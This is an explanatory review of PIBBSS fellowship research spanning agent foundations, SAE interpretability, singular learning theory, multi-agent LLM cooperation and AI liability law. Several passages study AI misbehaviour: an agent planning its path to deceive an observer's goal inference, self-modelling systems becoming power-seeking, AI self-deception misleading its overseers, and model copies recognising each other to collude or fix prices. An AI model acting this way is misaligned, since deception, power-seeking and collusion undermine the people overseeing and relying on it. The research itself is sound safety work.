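Most of the central ideas predate the fellowship. Scott Garrabrant of MIRI had conceived and developed the framework, originally called finite factored sets, and published a first proof of the theorem in 2021, building on earlier ideas from Sam Eisenstat. Matthias Mayer recast it in the form above and found a more elegant proof. Wache wrote most of the 2024 paper, worked out how the framework relates to causal graphs, connected it to the existing literature and developed examples. PIBBSS praised Wache's work as distillation that made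 difficult concepts accessible. That is a real contribution, but the method came from probability theory and alignment research itself, so this project offers little evidence about what outside sciences can contribute to alignment.

The theorem also takes the factors as given. Any distribution fits a trivial model with a single factor, but all non-constant variables in that model share the same history, so the theory yields nothing useful. For a brain or a neural network, the hard part would be finding informative factors. Garrabrant and colleagues mention interpretability as an application of interest but do not develop it. They suggest, more speculatively, that the framework could help describe agents as systems whose actions are caused by their own models of the consequences.

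### Which abstractions would an agent use?

A theory that handles every level of description still does not determine which levels an agent will think in. Some alignment researchers suspect that very different minds would arrive at many of the same concepts, such as "tree", because the world makes those concepts useful. They call these concepts natural abstractions. If an AI system shared our abstractions, people could more easily understand what it represents and tell it what they want.

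In 2023 Aysja Johnson argued that natural abstractions will tend to prevail over other ways of dividing up the world because they require less energy from an agent. The argument drew on how organisms power computation with ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. A second part of the project used case studies to clarify questions about agency and life.

This is one of the clearer attempts to apply a principle from biology to agents in general. Its weak point is the step from organisms to machines. An animal that wastes energy may starve, but standard training penalises a network for its errors, not its energy use. Engineers do limit the size of networks, which might exert a similar pressure, but someone would have to show that it favours the same abstractions.

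Nadine Spychala, a part-time fellow in 2024, used information theory to study levels of description. Researchers have proposed measures of emergence, the degree to which a whole behaves in ways that are not apparent from its parts taken separately. Spychala did a preliminary study of whether such measures could help evaluate the safety of AI systems.

### What makes behaviour goal-directed?

Two teams in the first cohort studied goal-oriented behaviour as a dynamical system, together with an idea they called relativistic agency. PIBBSS listed this work among the research it found most exciting. One of the teams posted two updates on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. The organisers' review doesn't give either team's definition of a goal.

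The general approach has a long history. A rule fixes how one state of a system leads to the next, and many such systems have an attractor, a state they approach from a wide range of starting points, and it is tempting to identify a system's goal with its attractor. A simple version of the rule is

dx/dt = −k(x − x*)

where x is the current state, x* the attractor and k the speed of approach. A room with a simple thermostat behaves roughly like this, with x* as the chosen temperature. So does a cup of coffee cooling on a table, but few people would say that the coffee is trying to reach 20 degrees.

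One way to tell a thermostat from a cup of coffee is to disturb their surroundings. If the weather turns cold, the thermostat holds the room near 20 degrees, while a cup left outdoors gets colder. But a cup in the heated room also returns to 20 degrees whatever the weather, because the thermostat controls the room's temperature. Whether a system resists disturbance therefore depends on where we draw its boundary. The name "relativistic agency" suggests an interest in how agency depends on an observer's description of a system in this way.

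In 2023, Brady Pelkey worked on causal incentives research, which uses causal graphs to identify which parts of an agent's environment it has reason to influence. Pelkey connected this research with causal models of systems that change continuously, and compared both with richer but less formal accounts of intentional action.

Tom Ringstrom, in the same cohort, asked how an observer infers a goal from behaviour and how an agent could take advantage of this. The project used linearly solvable Markov decision processes, a class of planning problems with unusually simple solutions. For these, an observer can efficiently apply Bayes' rule:

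P(goal | path) ∝ P(path | goal) × P(goal)

In a hypothetical building, 90% of people heading for the vault turn right at the first corner, as do 30% of people heading for the canteen. If both destinations are equally likely at first, someone who turns right is heading for the vault with probability 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. Someone who turns left is heading there with probability 0.1/(0.1 + 0.7), or 12.5%. A thief who understands that an observer reasons this way will therefore turn left, even though the walk is longer. Ringstrom wanted to write down what such a planner minimises and so identify what an agent needs to deceive. The observer's list of possible goals must already include the right ones, which is easier to ensure in a building than with an unfamiliar AI system.

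In 2024, Mateusz Bagiński took a less formal approach to investigating what drives the mental activity by which minds achieve goals. He used a "hermeneutic net", a method of clarifying concepts by examining them in relation to one another, and published the result as work in progress.

### Systems with a view of themselves

George Deane and Giles Howdle, both 2023 fellows, built on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the "intentional stance". We take this stance when we predict what something will do by treating it as having beliefs and desires, as when we say that a chess program wants to protect its queen. Deane and Howdle called a system "auto-intentional" if it takes this stance towards itself.

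Deane and Howdle explored the case that a system could learn to plan effectively by modelling its future self, and that it might become power-seeking as a result. People model their future selves when they put the alarm clock on the far side of the room because they expect to want more sleep in the morning. Similarly, an agent that expects to have aims next year has a reason to secure resources for them now.

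The argument describes a possible route to dangerous agency, but applying it requires a way to recognise systems that have taken that route. A language model can produce sentences about its own wishes because people write such sentences, so its self-descriptions alone don't show that it uses a model of itself to plan.

Deane also asked whether an AI system could deceive itself. Cognitive scientists have linked several mental disorders to a process in which thought settles into fixed patterns, or attention avoids unwelcome evidence, and delusions can form. If something similar happened in an AI system, the system could mislead the people who rely on its reports without any plan to do so.

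Urte Laukaityte drew on basal cognition, the study of cognitive abilities in cells and simple organisms. Michael Levin, one of its leading figures, uses the term "cognitive light cone" for the range of space and time over which a system can pursue goals. A bacterium follows nearby chemical changes over a few seconds, while a person can worry about the climate a hundred years from now. Laukaityte explored how memory contributes to forward-looking abilities, such as anticipation, in artificial systems. Even a bacterium needs some memory to tell whether the sugar concentration around it is rising, since it must compare the present level with the level a moment ago.

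Nora and Dusan list only one 2023 project, a legal paper, as published, so the work of Wood, Johnson, Pelkey, Ringstrom, Deane, Howdle and Laukaityte was then known mainly through reports and symposium talks.

In a 2024 project on consciousness, Euan McLean developed a framework for investigating whether large language models have experiences, and proposed experiments on metacognition, a system's knowledge of its own mental states. The experiments relied on a distinction between direct and indirect metacognition. For example, a person may notice an anxious feeling directly or infer it indirectly from a racing pulse. A language model might also describe itself correctly by indirect means, drawing on what it has read about such models. McLean's mentor said the work brought valuable new ideas to the field.

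During the summer, McLean also substantially revised his view of computational functionalism, the theory that carrying out the right computation is enough for consciousness. The theory matters to the experiments because, if it is false, a model could pass every test of self-knowledge and still experience nothing. He published a post from the project on LessWrong.

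## What did fellows from neuroscience, physics and mathematics find out about neural networks?

Fellows who studied neural networks could test their ideas on existing systems, unlike most fellows in agent foundations. They borrowed methods from neuroscience, cancer biology and a statistical theory that draws on algebraic geometry. They used physics mainly for ways of thinking about noise. The organisation's affiliates and staff, rather than its fellows, brought in computational mechanics and renormalisation, its better-known ideas from physics.

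### Reading a population instead of a neuron

A language model turns each word or piece of a word (a token) into long lists of numbers called activations. A single activation rarely has one clear meaning, and may be high for recipes, French verbs and dates. A single brain cell also often responds to several unrelated things, which is why many neuroscientists study whole populations of cells.

The activity of N brain cells at one moment can be treated as a point in a space with N dimensions. A cup seen from many angles then produces a cloud of points, and so does a face. How easily another part of the brain can tell cups from faces depends on the shapes of these clouds.

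A standard result shows how much the shape matters. Imagine a simple reader that multiplies each cell's activity by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. If someone scatters points at random and labels each one "yes" or "no" at random, the reader can usually get the labels right for up to 2N points. SueYeon Chung, Daniel Lee and Haim Sompolinsky extended this result from points to clouds in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (2018). In the extreme case, every cloud stretches without limit in D directions. The reader has to give the same answer everywhere in a cloud, so its weights must ignore all those directions. P clouds use up DP dimensions in this way and leave N − DP, so the limit is

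P = 2(N − DP), which gives P = 2N / (1 + 2D)

With 1,000 cells, the reader can handle 2,000 points but only about 667 lines or 182 five-dimensional clouds. A network that compresses its clouds can therefore separate more categories with the same number of cells.

In 2023, Nischal Mainali used similar geometric methods to study the properties and abilities of large language models. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, a mentor, told PIBBSS he strongly believed the findings were important for interpretability researchers, but the organisers' accounts don't include the findings. An unnamed 2023 fellow thought population geometry was a good candidate for interpretability but warned that some other neuroscience methods might not carry over.

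*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024) measured how many dimensions the activations effectively occupy at each layer of five language models. The number peaked at an intermediate stage, where the models first built a fuller linguistic representation of the text. Models that reached this stage at an earlier layer predicted text better. In the 2024 cohort, Jan Bauer also used geometry to study in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt.

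### Learning and reasoning

Some fellows compared whole learners instead of activations. A project that began in the 2022 fellowship became *Can Reinforcement Learning Model Learning Across Development?* by Sandbrink and colleagues, which PIBBSS lists as a publication at CogSci 2024, a cognitive science conference. Reinforcement learning describes animal behaviour in short experiments quite well, but it is less successful at explaining how behaviour develops over a lifetime, because an animal can't start its life again after a bad run.

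Sandbrink and colleagues built an artificial agent that learned from rewards in its environment within a single life. Across many simulated lives, an outer process adjusted the agent's intrinsic motivation, meaning rewards that the agent generates for itself, for instance for exploring. The resulting agents explored early in life and relied more on habit later, as many animals do. The work mostly applied ideas from machine learning to cognitive science. It is interesting for alignment because the outer process shapes what an agent finds rewarding, which resembles how evolution shaped human wants more closely than ordinary training does.

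Two other projects examined how to study a language model's mind-like properties. In 2023 Eleni Angelou tested how easily prompts could steer base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. Angelou then compared studying language models through their behaviour, as in behavioural psychology, with studying their internals, as in neuroscience. In 2024 Baram Sosis tried several methods for measuring what a language model believes while it writes out its reasoning, and attempted to apply models of bounded rationality, which describe decisions made with limited time and computing power. Both projects studied models from before developers routinely trained them to reason at length, so anyone wanting to use the results now would have to repeat the experiments.

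### What a sparse autoencoder assumes

Matthew Clarke spent about ten years in academic research, much of it modelling the regulatory networks of cancer cells, before joining the 2024 cohort. Clarke's project was on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a popular tool for interpreting a neural network's activations.

Many interpretability researchers think that a network represents more concepts than it has activations by giving each concept a direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network trained to recover those directions. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) distinguishes features, the concepts the model uses, from latents, the directions the SAE has learned, which may not match any feature.

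Let x be the list of activations. The SAE computes how strongly each latent is active, then uses those strengths to rebuild x:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each column of W₂ is the direction of one latent. In a standard version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + α(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₖ)

The first part penalises a poor copy of x. The second part penalises every active latent, so nearly all of them stay at zero for a given token. GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, has 768 activations at each such point. An SAE may describe them with tens of thousands of latents, of which only a few dozen are active at a time. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a latent and try to name it.

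The penalty on one latent doesn't depend on which others are active. An SAE therefore has no built-in way to represent that "Monday" and "Tuesday" belong together, and researchers usually interpret its latents one at a time. This is reasonable if latents occur independently.

### Which latents fire together?

Counting how often latents are active together can show whether they are independent. If one latent is active on 1% of tokens and another on 2%, both would be active on 0.02% by chance, or 200 tokens in a million. Clarke counted these overlaps and drew networks linking the latents that coincided, much as a biologist might map interactions in a cell.

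Clarke reported in *Features that Fire Together Wire Together* (2024) that latents fired together more often than expected by chance, even in large SAEs. PIBBSS describes the pattern as heavy-tailed, meaning that a few cases lie far above the typical one. Averages hide such cases, and a researcher who checked a few random pairs could easily conclude that there was no problem.

The latents that fired together formed clusters, and several clusters had a meaning as a group. One tracked the days of the week. Another tracked how far into a web address a token was, a continuous quantity that no single on-or-off latent describes well. In *Salaries for SAE Co-occurrence Project*, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom also reported clusters that seemed to track uncertainty about which meaning of a word applied. They were following up *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, which argued that some of a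 model's basic units have more than one dimension, and their early results suggested that there are more such cases than that paper had found.

The weekday cluster shows how latents can combine. In a comment on *Broken Latents*, a post about SAEs trained on artificial data, Clarke described a separate latent for each day and another that depended on whether the token began with a space. When a day's latent and the space latent were both active, each had about half its usual strength. Someone who looked only at the strength of the "Monday" latent might wrongly conclude that the model was less sure it was reading about Monday.

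It is less clear how much this matters for interpretation. In a symposium talk, Clarke concluded that researchers could understand only some of the clusters by examining latents separately. A later summary, *SAE Latent Co-occurrence*, however, concludes that latents remain largely interpretable on their own. It also concludes that clusters become smaller and rarer as SAEs get wider, so the problem mostly affects small SAEs with coarse latents. A wide SAE has room to split a general latent into specific ones, which reduces the need for combinations.

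Bhatnagar and Bloom helped Clarke finish the study after the fellowship. The three had asked for between $6,400 and $18,800 on Manifund, a funding site, but received no bids. Clarke published the full account, *Compositionality and Ambiguity*, in December 2024. It covered GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, both far smaller than today's leading models. The team had also hoped to change the activity of whole clusters and see how the model's output changed, which would have been stronger evidence than counting.

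### What happened to the independence assumption

Researchers have since confirmed Clarke's basic worry, and some of their results are less reassuring than Clarke's later summary. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) includes experiments on artificial data in which the true features are known. Its training method recovered the features only when a measure of their co-occurrence stayed below

1/√n

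where n is the number of features. With 10,000 features the limit is 0.01, and with a million it is 0.001. The more features a model has, the less they may overlap in time if this method is to find them all. The data were much tidier than language, but the result gives a reason why Clarke's counts matter: if features coincide too often, an SAE may not learn the right directions in the first place.

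*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) reports the kind of intervention that Clarke's team had hoped to make. Each latent corresponded to at most one concept, but strengthening or weakening a latent generally affected many concepts. This happened even when the training data contained the concepts in even proportions, so correlated data alone can't explain it. A latent with a clear label may therefore still be a poor means of controlling the model.

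*Beyond a Bag of Features* analyzes the whole set of active latents. If latents worked like words in a bag, changing one part of a sentence's meaning should change the matching part of the set. This held for simple synthetic inputs, but in natural text the change in the set did not match the change in meaning that a person would see. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) extends the criticism to images. The details of Clarke's clusters may well be specific to two old models, but the advice to look at latents in groups is still sound.

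### Singular learning theory

Other fellows asked why training produces the networks it does. Neural networks often have enough parameters to memorise their training data, yet they usually perform well on new data. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory offers an explanation. Many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour, so a network is effectively simpler than its parameter count suggests.

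The theory is about Bayesian inference, in which a learner starts with a probability for every possible setting of the parameters and updates all of them on the data. After n observations, the learner can measure how well a region of settings is doing by its free energy:

Fₙ = −log ∫ exp(−n Lₙ(w)) φ(w) dw

Here Lₙ(w) is the average error with parameters w, and φ(w) is the starting probability. The integral covers the region, and a lower free energy means a higher probability. Watanabe showed that for large n

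Fₙ ≈ n Lₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + bounded terms

where w₀ is the best setting in the region. The number λ, called the learning coefficient, measures complexity. The whole number m, the multiplicity, makes a smaller correction. Among regions that fit the data equally well, the learner comes to favour the one with the smallest λ.

Both numbers describe volume. If V(ε) is the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum, then for small ε, as Corlouer and Macé, in *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, explain,

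V(ε) ∝ ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1)

Take two models with two parameters each, both ranging from −1 to 1. In the regular model the loss is w₁² + w₂², which is zero only at the origin. The settings with a loss below ε form a disc with area πε, so λ is 1. (In a regular model, λ is always half the number of parameters.) In the singular model the loss is w₁²w₂², which is zero whenever either parameter is zero. The good settings now form a cross with area

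4√ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε))

so λ is 1/2 and m is 2.

| | Regular: w₁² + w₂² | Singular: w₁²w₂² |
|---|---|---|
| Settings with zero loss | One point | Two crossing lines |
| Learning coefficient λ | 1 | 1/2 |
| Multiplicity m | 1 | 2 |
| Share of the square with loss below 0.0001 | 0.008% | 5.6% |
| Complexity penalty at n = 10,000 | 9.2 | 2.4 |

The penalties differ by about 6.8. Free energy is a logarithm, so if both models fit equally well, a Bayesian should favour the singular one by about 900 to 1.

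That figure leaves out the bounded terms. If we spread the starting probability evenly over the square, we can calculate the integrals for these two losses directly, and the ratio is about 630 to 1. In a close comparison, an error of that size could change which model is preferred.

Yevgeny Liokumovich, the mathematics professor from Toronto in the 2024 cohort, worked on this part of the formula. Liokumovich derived higher-order and constant terms of the free energy, and extended the Jeffreys prior to singular models. The Jeffreys prior is a standard choice of starting probability that gives each region weight according to how many distinguishable models it contains:

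φ(w) ∝ √det I(w)

The Fisher information matrix I(w) measures how much the model's predictions change as its parameters change. If a model depends only on the product w₁w₂, we can always raise one parameter and lower the other without changing any prediction. The determinant of I(w) is then zero everywhere, so the usual formula gives no prior. Liokumovich's project connected this to minimum description length, the principle of preferring the model that gives the shortest complete description of the data. As the founders had hoped, a specialist in geometric analysis had found a problem in learning theory that suited that training.

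### Does real training follow the theory?

Nobody trains large networks by full Bayesian inference. Developers use stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and its variants, which estimate the slope of the loss from a small random batch of data at each step. This adds noise to the basic training rule:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η∇L(wₜ) + ηξₜ

where ξₜ is the noise that comes from using a batch instead of all the data, and the step size η is known as the learning rate. If singular learning theory is to explain real networks, SGD has to prefer the same regions that a Bayesian would. Guillaume Corlouer tested this in the 2023 fellowship and continued the work in 2024 as an affiliate.

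Corlouer and Macé used models with one or two parameters so that they could compare training with the exact Bayesian answer. Each model predicts y as Q(w)x, where Q is a polynomial, while the true y is pure noise, so the loss is Q(w)² apart from constants. They ran 10,000 simulations of 500 steps for the first loss in the table, and 1,000 simulations of 5,000 steps for the two losses with two parameters. The table uses the standard values of λ, which are half the values from the post's simplified formula.

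| Loss | What the theory favours | What SGD did |
|---|---|---|
| (w + a)²(w − a)⁴ | The flat minimum at a (λ = 1/4) over the sharp one at −a (λ = 1/2) | Almost all runs ended at a |
| (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁² | The origin (λ = 1/3) over the rest of the line w₁ = 0 (λ = 1/2) | Runs moved slowly towards the origin |
| (w + a)⁴(w − a)⁶ | The minimum at a (λ = 1/6) over the one at −a (λ = 1/4) | No run that started near −a escaped |
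| (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁⁴ | The origin over the rest of the line, but only through m (λ = 1/4 for both) | Runs stopped on the line and stayed there |

SGD behaved as the theory predicted in the first two cases but not in the last two. Noise caused the difference. On the line w₁ = 0, the model already predicts as well as possible, so the true slope is zero and only noise can move the parameters. For these models, the noise is the slope of Q multiplied by a random number. With the second loss, Q slopes sideways on the line, so each batch pushes the parameters off it. The true slope then pulls them partly back and partly towards the origin. As a result, the parameters zigzag towards the origin and slow down as they get close.

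With the fourth loss, Q is flat in every direction on the line. Every batch then gives a slope of zero, and the parameters stay where they are. Corlouer and Macé call such directions sticky. They proved that, for models of this type, the strength of the noise near a minimum is proportional to the curvature of the loss, so the noise disappears in the directions where the loss is flattest. A Bayesian learner does not get stuck this way, because it weighs all settings at once without moving between them.

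The fourth case is weaker evidence against the theory than it looks. Because λ is the same at the origin and elsewhere on the line, a Bayesian's preference for the origin grows very slowly with more data. The third case is better evidence against the theory because the coefficients there clearly differ.

In the first case, gradient descent and a Bayesian both leave the sharp minimum, but for different reasons, so the result doesn't show that they would generally agree. Gradient descent can't settle in a minimum if the learning rate times the curvature exceeds 2, since each step then overshoots by more than the last. In the main run, with a = 1.8 and a learning rate of 0.01, that product is about 1.7 at the sharp minimum, so a few unlucky batches could push a run out. Escape also required a learning rate above roughly 0.007, and making the minimum sharper helped escape more than raising the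 barrier hindered it. A Bayesian leaves the sharp minimum because it contains fewer good settings.

Corlouer and Macé point out that their models are very far from real networks. They used artificial data, and developers of large language models usually stop training before the parameters settle in any minimum. Wesley Erickson, a 2024 fellow, studied heavy-tailed noise, in which rare batches push the parameters unusually far. This is another way training may depart from the simple picture.

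### Later work on the gap between SGD and Bayes

Theorists have since made the relation between SGD and Bayesian inference more precise. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues found in *What is the Long-Run Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent?* that SGD divides its time among regions much as a physical system at a fixed temperature does, with the learning rate as the temperature. The energy of a region depends on the noise as well as the loss. This fits the simulations, in which the learning rate determined whether runs escaped.

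In *Almost Bayesian*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, Hennick and De Baerdemacker compare late training to a fluid spreading through porous rock. They conclude that with reasonable settings, if SGD settles at all, it settles locally into a version of the Bayesian answer adjusted for how accessible each region is. Sticky directions can make a region hard to reach, so their theory includes Corlouer's exception.

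*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) proves that Langevin dynamics, a method related to SGD, is pulled from less singular regions towards more singular ones, and that the pull grows without limit near the more singular ones. Langevin dynamics adds its own random noise at every step, so the noise doesn't vanish in flat directions. The theorem also requires a kind of smooth loss that networks with ReLU units don't have. The result therefore supports the theory but doesn't remove the obstacle that Corlouer and Macé found for ordinary SGD.

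Other researchers have already applied the theory to networks, although it is not yet settled how well it describes SGD. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) estimated a local version of λ while small transformers trained, and used plateaus in the estimate to divide training into stages.

*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) combines singular learning theory with the SAEs that Clarke studied. It uses a measure from the theory to group tokens by how parts of a language model respond to small changes in the data, then looks for an SAE latent that matches each group. To match, a latent had to be active in at least 80% of a group's sampled examples. Of 510 groups, 259 had a match, and nearly all the matching latents were active in fewer than 5% of examples from other groups. Two methods with very different assumptions thus found much of the same structure. For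 the other 251 groups, it is unclear from this comparison whether the SAE missed something real or the grouping produced something that isn't there.

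## What came of applying biology, social science and law to AI?

Developers increasingly run language models in groups of agents that divide up work, bargain and copy one another. Several fellows tried to predict what such groups will do, using what biologists and economists know about ants, evolution and reputation. Others studied the rules that govern groups, from unwritten norms to the law on who pays for accidents.

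### Army ants and groups of language models

Matthew Lutz came to the 2023 fellowship from research on army ants, whose workers link their bodies into structures that other ants walk on. In *Individual error correction drives responsive self-assembly of army ant scaffolds* (2021), Lutz and colleagues made wild colonies cross slopes of different steepness. On steep slopes, some ants stopped and clung to the surface, forming a scaffold that kept other ants from slipping and losing their prey. In the team's model, each ant responds only to its own slips, sometimes by stopping and holding on. As the scaffold grows, fewer ants slip and join it, so it stops growing at about the right size without any ant knowing how big it is.

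In the fellowship, Lutz looked for capabilities that might emerge in a group of language models but not in a single, more powerful model. A developer who runs safety tests on one model at a time might miss something that a thousand copies do together, just as nobody could discover a scaffold made of ants by examining one ant. Nora and Dusan describe the project as a range of experiments but report no results from them.

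One weakness in the comparison with ants is that natural selection has acted on whole colonies for millions of years, which helps explain why the simple habits of individual ants together produce something useful. There is less reason to expect the same of language models unless somebody trains or selects them as groups.

But groups of models have some properties of their own. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had pairs of agents repeatedly choose a name and rewarded them for choosing the same one. Populations settled on a single name without central coordination. Some populations favoured a particular name even when individual agents showed no preference, and a committed minority could make the rest switch.

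Two other 2023 fellows worked on similar questions. Sambita Modak prompted versions of GPT-3, an early large language model, repeatedly to see how traits of the text evolved. Modak also studied how interacting agents behave when they have to share space and resources, and reviewed the similarities and differences between evolution in biology and in language models. Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier looked for risks in systems of several language models and for tests that might detect those risks. One experiment was on whether models can recognise text they wrote themselves, which copies of a model could use to favour each other. Hoelscher-Obermaier also criticised MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark meant to measure ethical behaviour in language models.

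### How cooperation evolves in the Donor Game

Aron Vallinder's 2024 project used evolutionary theory more directly. Selection can act on a series of deployed agents because they form a population, which a training run normally lacks. The agents differ in their models and prompts, users keep the ones that do well, and new agents can copy old ones. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) studied a simplified version of this process. Edward Hughes, Vallinder's mentor, works at Google DeepMind.

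The agents play the Donor Game, a standard way to study why people help strangers. Twelve agents start with 10 units each and play 12 rounds. In each round they form random pairs, and one agent in each pair may give units to the other, who receives twice as many. The agents then swap roles. If every donor gave everything, half the agents would finish with 61,440 units and half with none, an average of 30,720. If nobody gave anything, everyone would finish with 10.

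A donor can gain from giving only through its reputation. Suppose that a gift costs the donor c and is worth b to the recipient, and that donors know a recipient's record with probability q. A policy of helping only those who have helped others can then hold off simple free riders if

qb > c

In this game the recipient gains twice what the donor gives up, so cooperation requires donors to know the recipient's record more than half the time. But agents who help everybody do as well as agents who refuse misers, and if the indiscriminate helpers become common, misers can return. Cooperation is more stable if an agent can refuse a miser and keep its good reputation. Donors then need to know how the recipient treated its last partner and how that partner had treated others. Vallinder and Hughes therefore showed donors a chain of this information going back up to three rounds.

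(They also say that no agent meets the same partner twice. That is impossible with 12 agents and 12 rounds, but the donors see no history of their own dealings, so they have little opportunity to trade favours directly.)

Strategies pass between generations as text. Each agent writes a one-sentence strategy before its first game. Vallinder and Hughes keep the six highest-scoring agents and replace the others with new agents, which read the survivors' strategies and scores and write modified versions. This continues for ten generations. Nobody retrains the models, so only the strategies evolve.

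Vallinder and Hughes ran this process five times with each of three models, and another five times with an option to punish, which let a donor spend some units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's.

| Model | Change in share donated, per generation, in the best run | Encounters with punishment | Effect of the punishment option on final resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +4.35% | 0.06% | Increase |
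| Gemini 1.5 Flash | +1.23% | 14.29% | Large decrease |
| GPT-4o | −1.65% | 1.65% | Little change |

Only the Claude societies clearly became richer over the generations. One Claude agent in the first generation opened with a gift of 40%. An agent in the tenth opened with 62% and gave less to anyone who had recently donated under 24%. The GPT-4o agents from the same two generations opened with 20% and 6%. The models ranked in the same order when gifts grew by a factor of 1.5 or 3 instead of 2. When donors saw only one round of history, cooperation weakened among the Claude agents and disappeared among the Gemini agents.

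Two of the five Claude runs failed, although Vallinder and Hughes call the Claude societies reliably cooperative. The first generation in those two runs gave away 44% and 47% on average, compared with 50%, 53% and 54% in the successful runs. A society may slide into mutual distrust when initial giving is below some threshold, but five runs are too few to establish this. The benefit of punishment is also hard to interpret. The Claude agents punished in only 0.06% of encounters, a few times across all five runs, so any benefit came from the threat of punishment, the changed instructions or chance.

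It is also unclear how much of the improvement is due to selection. Biologists separate selection from biased copying with the Price equation:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is an agent's generosity, w is the number of copies it leaves, and Δz is the difference in generosity between the agent and its copies. A bar marks an average. The first term is positive if generous agents leave more copies, and the second is positive if the copies tend to be more generous than the originals.

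Both terms may have mattered for Claude. Increasingly generous agents survived in six generations of its best run, compared with two for GPT-4o. But new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. If biased copying explains most of the change in generosity, the experiment mainly measures how generous each model is inclined to be. Vallinder and Hughes suggest testing this by introducing new agents into a fixed population.

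*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) suggests that better reasoning doesn't guarantee more cooperation. In the study, language models played a public goods game, in which everyone gains if all contribute but each player gains by holding back. The models could also pay to reward or punish one another. Some ordinary language models sustained high cooperation, while reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 struggled to cooperate. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the rankings are out of date, but the differences between them are a good reason to test new models in groups.

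High scores aren't always good either, because agents that cooperate well could help competing companies fix prices. Vallinder and Hughes leave open how to build agents that cooperate when it benefits society but refuse to collude against it.

### Learning a community's rules by watching

The agents in the Donor Game had to invent their own norms, whereas Ninell Oldenburg's 2023 project studied how a newcomer could learn norms that a community already has. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built agents that assume the others share some set of rules. When one of these agents sees another pass up an easy gain, it takes this as evidence of a rule.

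The agents live in a simulated orchard and earn rewards by eating apples. Apples grow back more slowly when the nearby river is dirty. A rule can prohibit an action, such as taking apples from someone else's land, or require one by a deadline. For example, cleaners must clean the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30% dirty.

The learner considers 68 possible rules. These can form about 3 × 10²⁰ different sets, far too many to compare, so the learner updates its belief in each rule separately:

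P(rule | action) ∝ P(action | rule) × P(rule)

To estimate P(action | rule), the learner works out what an agent who likes apples and knows the rule would do. It gives each action a value Q, which includes a penalty for breaking the rule, and treats the probability of the action as proportional to e^Q.

Suppose an agent walks past a neighbour's apples, and taking one is worth 1.4 more to it than walking on. Without a rule, it would take an apple with a probability of about 80%. If a rule adds a penalty of 3.6, the probability falls to about 10%. A learner that starts with a 5% belief in the rule and sees the agent walk on now believes in it with probability

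(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95) ≈ 19%

After four such observations the belief reaches 96%. If the learner then sees one theft, it falls back to about 73%.

In the main experiment, a learner watched three experienced agents that followed five rules. It picked up most of the rules within 300 steps, while earlier methods that learn habits from punishment needed millions. Communities with the rules collected more apples and let fewer fields dry out than communities without them.

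By the end, the learner had found 83% of the real rules on average, but only 32% of the rules it inferred were real, or about four real rules and nine false ones. For instance, the experienced agents never let the river become very dirty, so the learner inferred that moving was forbidden when the river was more than 55% dirty. Other false rules were near-copies of real ones, because the learner updates each rule separately and can't take into account that another rule already explains what it saw.

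It had the opposite trouble with a farmer's duty to pay the cleaner in apples. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to pay and often failed, so the learner's belief in this duty reached only about 40%.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan then replaced older agents with newcomers over several generations. Prohibitions survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but obligations died out even when agents lived for 600, probably because fewer agents demonstrated them. The agents also reconsidered which rules to follow every ten steps and often abandoned an obligation halfway. In another experiment, three learners started without any rules and converged on a shared set, but many of the rules served no purpose.

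The largest gap for alignment is how to motivate agents to follow rules. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan gave their agents a built-in penalty for breaking rules, and they argue that we can often design machines to be motivated to comply. Much of alignment research is about whether anyone can do that reliably for very capable systems. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also acknowledge that an agent that learns from what people do will learn their bad customs.

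### Charging for a catastrophe that did not happen

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who then worked mainly on climate law and policy, used the 2023 fellowship to study tort law, which determines when someone who harms another person must pay compensation. He wants to use it to make AI companies bear the risks they impose on other people.

Under ordinary negligence law, a victim must show that the company failed to take some reasonable precaution. This is difficult when nobody knows how to make advanced AI safe, and courts don't treat declining to build the system as a reasonable precaution. Weil therefore proposes strict liability, under which the company pays for the harm no matter how careful it was. Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that the law already treats people who use dynamite or keep a pet tiger this way.

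But strict liability works only if the company can pay. In AXRP's *28 - Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, Weil said that insurance policies tend to top out at around $10 billion. A larger disaster could bankrupt the company, and after human extinction no lawsuit would be possible. Weil proposes that when a smaller accident shows that a company took these risks, the court should make it pay punitive damages for them, on top of compensation.

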